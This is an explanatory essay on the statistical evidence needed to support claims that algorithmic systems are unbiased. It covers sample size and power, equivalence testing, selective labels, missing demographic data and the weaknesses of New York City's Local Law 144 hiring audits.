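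A claim is testable if it names the measure, the groups, the threshold and the largest gap the organisation will tolerate. The organisation should write these down before the test, because choosing them afterwards often makes it possible to find a flattering result. In the two-group example, a developer could truthfully report that 70% of flags were correct in each group and leave out the false positive rates of 36% and 8.6%.

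The choice of threshold can also hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. An audit that used the median as its threshold would find no difference. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, 13% of the men and 7% of the women get an interview.

Auditors can also pick the data or models that give the best-looking results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of hiring audits in New York City, mentions this practice, which researchers call discrimination-hacking. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women. In a random sample of 100 men and 100 women, the gap would vanish or reverse by chance about 9% of the time. An auditor who drew ten such samples and published only the best would have about a 60% chance of reporting that women did at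 least as well as men.

Publishing the plan in advance, as the researchers running the trial of race-blind charging did, lets outsiders check that nobody changed it later. The plan should also justify the tolerated gap in terms of how many people it would affect. If a system screens 100,000 people in each group who should not be flagged, a gap of one percentage point in false positive rates means 1,000 more wrongful flags in one group than in the other. The results should include each group's rates, because a gap can close when one group's rate gets worse.

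### A small gap or a small sample?

Organisations often test whether a difference between groups is statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. If it isn't significant, they may report that they found no bias, which can be a serious mistake when the sample is small.

Suppose a system's true false positive rates are 5% in one group and 7% in the other. A test with 200 people in each group who should not be flagged would miss this difference about 87% of the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. The number of people this requires in each group is approximately

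n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With rates of 5% and 7%, the answer is about 2,200 people per group. All of them must be people for whom the outcome is not true, because only they can be false positives. If the base rate is 30%, the tester therefore needs about 3,200 people from that group, and must know the true outcome for each of them.

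Even a large test that finds no significant difference does not show that two rates are equal. Equivalence testing deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is too large and looks for evidence that it isn't. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The organisation may claim that the groups are equal for practical purposes only if the whole interval lies within the gap it decided to tolerate. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval here, which is slightly less strict.)

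The table shows four possible results when the tolerated gap is three percentage points in either direction. The samples include only people the system should not flag.

| People per group | Wrongly flagged in each group | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference? | Shown to be within three points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 and 14 | −2.7 to 6.7 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 250 and 350 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
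| 5,000 | 250 and 255 | −0.8 to 1.0 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 250 and 500 | 4.0 to 6.0 | Yes | No |

The top two rows have the same false positive rates, 5% for one group and 7% for the other. With 200 people per group, the difference is not significant, but the true gap could be almost seven points. With 5,000 per group, the difference is significant but small enough to meet the standard. Someone who looked only at significance would prefer the system tested on 200 people per group, even though the evidence that it meets the standard is weaker.

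Showing that the gap in error rates between two groups is small requires a larger sample the smaller the gap allowed. If both groups have a true false positive rate of 5%, a test needs about 2,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below two percentage points, and about 10,000 per group to have the same chance of showing that it is below one.

A test that finds no errors can also mislead. A face-matching system with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors in 300 independent trials about 5% of the time. A perfect result in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a true error rate of nearly 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Two groups could both have perfect results in such a test even if the true error rate was 1% for one and zero for the other.

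The trials must also be independent. If the 300 trials used ten photographs each of 30 people, and the software always gave the same result for the same face, the 300 trials would provide only as much evidence as 30. The true error rate could then be as high as 9.5%. So the FTC was right to make IntelliVision record the number of different people as well as the number of images. The National Physical Laboratory's thousands of searches, for example, used only 401 volunteers.

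### Check the recorded outcomes

Error rates measure how often a system's flags disagree with the labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. An organisation should therefore check its label against another record of what it cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared a hospital's cost-based risk scores with patients' chronic illnesses.

A label that depends on someone's judgment needs a further check, because the system may influence that judgment. Suppose investigators in the two-group example know whom the system flagged and tend to trust it. In group A, they wrongly confirm 60 of the 180 false positives. The records would then show that 80% of flags in A were correct instead of the true 70%, and that the false positive rate was 27% instead of 36%. The investigators' mistakes would make the system look both more accurate and fairer.

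Reviewers can test whether outcomes are biased by judging a random sample of cases again without seeing the flag, the first decision or the person's group. The sample should include people the system did not flag, or the reviewers will find wrongful flags but no missed cases. Two reviewers should also judge some of the same cases independently. If they disagree about one case in ten, a claim that two groups' error rates are within two percentage points of each other needs evidence that the reviewers' mistakes affect both groups equally.

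Some labels have faults that reviewing the files can't reveal. Arrest records, for example, omit crimes that the police never heard about. Surveys of victims can give some idea of how many crimes are missing, but they rarely identify the offenders. Without better evidence, an organisation that predicts arrests should claim only that its errors in predicting arrests are equal across groups.

### Account for the outcomes nobody saw

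A decision can prevent anyone from learning the outcome, which is called the selective labels problem. If a flag meant detention in the two-group example, the court would see outcomes only for the people it released. It would know that 320 people in group A and 640 in group B were released and not rearrested, but not how many of the 600 people detained in A and the 200 in B would also have avoided rearrest if released.

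If all of them would have been rearrested, the false positive rate would be zero in both groups. If none would have been, the rate would be 65% in A and 24% in B. The court's records alone are therefore consistent with equal false positive rates and with a gap of up to 65 points.

One response is to estimate the missing outcomes of detained people from the outcomes of released people with similar files. But the judge may have detained someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as their behaviour in court, so the two groups may be less similar than their files suggest.

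Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution, which they described in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* in 2017. They used records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and took advantage of the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. If the court assigns cases at random, the two judges see similar defendants, and researchers can compare the algorithm with the stricter judge:

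1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are known.
2. Use the algorithm to choose the ten riskiest, as if to detain them. This leaves 80.
3. Compare how many of these 80 missed their court dates with the figure for the 80 whom the strict judge released.

The same method can test for unequal errors. The lenient judge released the ten defendants the algorithm would have detained, so researchers can see how many of them came to court. Each one who did counts as an error by the algorithm, and over many cases researchers can count these errors separately for each race.

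Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. They also found that it could make gains while reducing racial disparities in detention. These estimates relied partly on predicted outcomes for detained defendants, so they are less certain than a direct comparison of people who were released.

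The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, or nearly so, and the judges differ in how many people they release. It can't show what would happen if people whom even the lenient judge detained were released, and it tests the algorithm only in combination with that judge's decisions.

Welfare offices and lenders can collect some of the missing outcomes. An office can investigate a small random sample of applications that it would normally leave alone, and a bank can approve a few loans that it would normally refuse. The random checks would burden some people who had done nothing wrong, and the office might need many of them. If 7% of applications had problems, 500 random checks would find about 35, too few to usefully compare missed cases between groups. A court would find it much harder to justify a similar experiment with detention.

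### Combined groups and missing data

A system can treat races and sexes equally on average while treating some combinations of race and sex very differently. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of Black women and white men but only 2% of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the false positive rate is 6% for each race and each sex, so only a test of the combinations would find the problem.

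Testing combinations of groups takes more data, because each combination needs a large enough sample of its own. More comparisons also produce more false alarms, so researchers searching for bias should require stronger evidence from each one. A company claiming that no group is at a disadvantage has to meet the standard in every comparison, so adding groups makes its claim harder to support. The company could make the claim easier to support by testing fewer groups, which is another reason to name the groups in advance.

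Organisations often don't know everyone's race or sex. Leaving out people with missing data is safe only if they resemble the others, and an organisation can't simply assume that. Gerchick and colleagues suggest calculating the best and worst cases. If x people did not state their race, a group's true selection rate must lie between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

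where "selected" and "applicants" count only people known to belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the group and was rejected. The upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and were selected.

Suppose an employer's tool advances 500 of 1,000 white applicants (50%) and 190 of 400 Black applicants (47.5%), and another 200 applicants did not state their race. Depending on how many of those 200 were Black and how many advanced, the true rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 32% to 65%. If the white rate stayed at 50%, the Black rate could be much lower or much higher.

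The employer can narrow this range without learning anyone's race, because it knows how many of the 200 people with missing data it advanced. Suppose it advanced 95 and rejected 105. The lowest possible rate for Black applicants is 190 out of 505, or 38%, if all 105 rejected people were Black and none of the 95 advanced were. The highest is 285 out of 495, or 58%, if the reverse were true. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish results for people with missing data for this reason. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on an unchecked assumption.

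### Test the decisions that people receive

Decisions can be biased even when the scores behind them are not. Suppose a system flags 200 of 1,000 people in each of two groups. Human reviewers dismiss 100 of the flags in the first group but only 50 in the second, so 100 people in the first group and 150 in the second are investigated. An audit of the software would find that it flagged both groups at the same rate, even though people in the second group were 50% more likely to be investigated.

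Organisations should record each score, each flag, each human decision to follow or override the flag, and the final result. These records would show whether reviewers increase or reduce disparities in the software's output. An audit of the software alone misses these changes, so it can make the whole process look more or less biased than it is.

The test has to cover live use because applicants and reviewers may differ from those in the test data. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, appeared balanced by nationality in testing but not in its pilot. The organisation should repeat the test regularly and whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the instructions to staff.

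To claim that a system reduced bias, an organisation also has to know how biased decisions were without it. A comparison with the previous year is weak evidence, because the applicants, the economy or the staff may have changed. A randomised trial gives much stronger evidence. The organisation randomly assigns cases to the old process or the new one, so any difference beyond chance must come from the process.

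Such a trial needs a large sample because it compares two gaps, each of which is a difference between two groups. Suppose the old process wrongly flags 7% of one group and 5% of the other, and the new system would wrongly flag 5% of both. For 80% power to detect this change, the trial needs more than 16,000 people who should not be flagged, about 4,100 from each group under each process. The planned trial of race-blind charging, with about 49,000 cases, is therefore not too large.

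A trial can make a system's effect look smaller than it is if staff who handle both kinds of case learn from the new system and change how they treat people under the old process. Assigning whole offices at random avoids this, but it usually requires more cases because decisions within an office tend to be alike. A trial also does not by itself reveal missing outcomes. If the new process detains fewer people from one group, the trial can show that the system caused the change, but not how many of those detained would have offended if released.

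### Let outsiders repeat the test

The company selling or using a system has an interest in a favourable result. An outside auditor helps, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor and can hire another if it dislikes the findings. A stronger safeguard is to publish enough for people with no connection to the company to repeat the analysis. They need to know the version of the system, the threshold, the dates, how the tester selected the data, and the number of people each percentage is based on.

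If privacy law prevents an organisation from releasing individual records, the organisation can still run code written by outsiders and return totals for each group, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. Repeating the original calculation can reveal mistakes in the analysis. Finding out whether the result applies more widely requires new data, which outsiders could collect by testing the system on new people.

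Under the FTC's order, IntelliVision has to keep its test records and give them to the regulator on request, but it does not have to publish them. A customer who reads a claim about bias still has to trust that the company tested properly.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make such evidence public. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

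The audits report an impact ratio for each race, each sex and each combination of the two. The auditor calculates the ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate among the groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

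Analysts often judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

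The impact ratio measures statistical parity. It doesn't take into account whether applicants are suited to the job, so it can't show whether the tool rejects more good applicants from one group than from another, or whether a high score means the same thing for both. A tool that selected people at random would usually have excellent impact ratios in a large sample.

The four-fifths rule is also a crude test of parity because it ignores sample size. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, so chance could explain the whole difference. With 10,000 of each, selection rates of 50% and 45% would give a ratio of 0.9 and satisfy the rule, but 500 fewer women than men would advance. The rule is most lenient when a tool advances nearly everyone. If 98% of men and 90% of women advance, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five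 times as often as men.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, written for 31 organisations, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance*, an earlier analysis, looks more favourable, with 96% of its 386 ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because those 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, or about 30 each, so even a few low ratios in every hundred could leave most reports with at least one.

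Judged by the standard set out above, the audits have serious weaknesses:

- **Threshold.** Audits of scoring tools use the median, but employers set their own thresholds for deciding who advances.
- **Data.** The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.
- **Small groups.** Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often meant that Native American and Pacific Islander applicants had no published ratio.
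- **Missing information.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for.
- **Final decisions.** The audits examine one tool at a time, not the interviews and human decisions that follow.

The missing information could change many of the results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated best and worst cases for audits that disclosed how much was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. When they assumed instead that people with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. Both percentages include any ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, so they may overstate how many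 passing results the missing data could overturn.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real hiring. The law allows this when there are not enough past cases, and 16% of the reports did it. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Results like these can't be used to judge whether a tool is fair.

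Vendors and auditors made strong claims based on weak audits. One vendor said its audit had kept "any biases" from influencing its screening, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Press reports also overstated the law from the beginning. A 2023 NBC News headline said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", when the law only required them to measure selection rates.

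*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found only 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An employer that disliked its audit results could also stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply, so the published results may be better than those for hiring tools in general.

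Outsiders also have trouble following the results over time, because the city has no public collection of audits and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a 2024 report. They recommend a central register, permanent copies and a standard format that software can read.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's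 complaints line, 75% of which never reached the department.

The city had relied mainly on complaints, a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know how a tool scored them or anyone else. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations proactively or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

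Enforcement may become stricter. Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it brought the IntelliVision case, has run the city department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained staff, money and a research and analytics division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

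Federal support for this kind of measurement is weakening. New York City's audits use the race and sex categories from reports that employers file with the federal government. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing those reports. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC also planned to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026. Neither change would repeal the city's law, but employers might collect less of the information its audits need.

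Better enforcement would produce more audits, but under the present rules each one would still measure only selection rates at one stage of hiring. A published audit can support a claim that a tool selected similar shares of each group in a particular dataset, but not that the employer's hiring is unbiased.

### Match the claim to the evidence

The evidence organisations need depends on how much they claim. Many could avoid exaggeration by making a narrower claim from the table below instead of calling their system unbiased.

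| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The gap on one measure is smaller | Each group's rate before and after the change, on the same cases, with a confidence interval for the reduction |
| The test found no significant difference | A confidence interval showing how large a difference the test could have missed |
| The groups are equal on a named measure, within a stated tolerance | A confidence interval inside a tolerance set in advance, at the threshold in use, for every relevant combination of groups, with valid labels and a way to account for missing outcomes |
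| The system does not respond to a person's race | Tests that change only race, both when it is stated and when names or addresses suggest it |
| Final decisions are equal on a named measure | The evidence for equality on that measure, collected from final decisions in live use, including human overrides, and updated regularly |
| The system made decisions fairer | A comparison of final decisions with those under the previous process, ideally in a randomised trial |
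| The system is unbiased | Evidence for every reasonable meaning of the word, in a form that outsiders can check. If base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no evidence can be sufficient |
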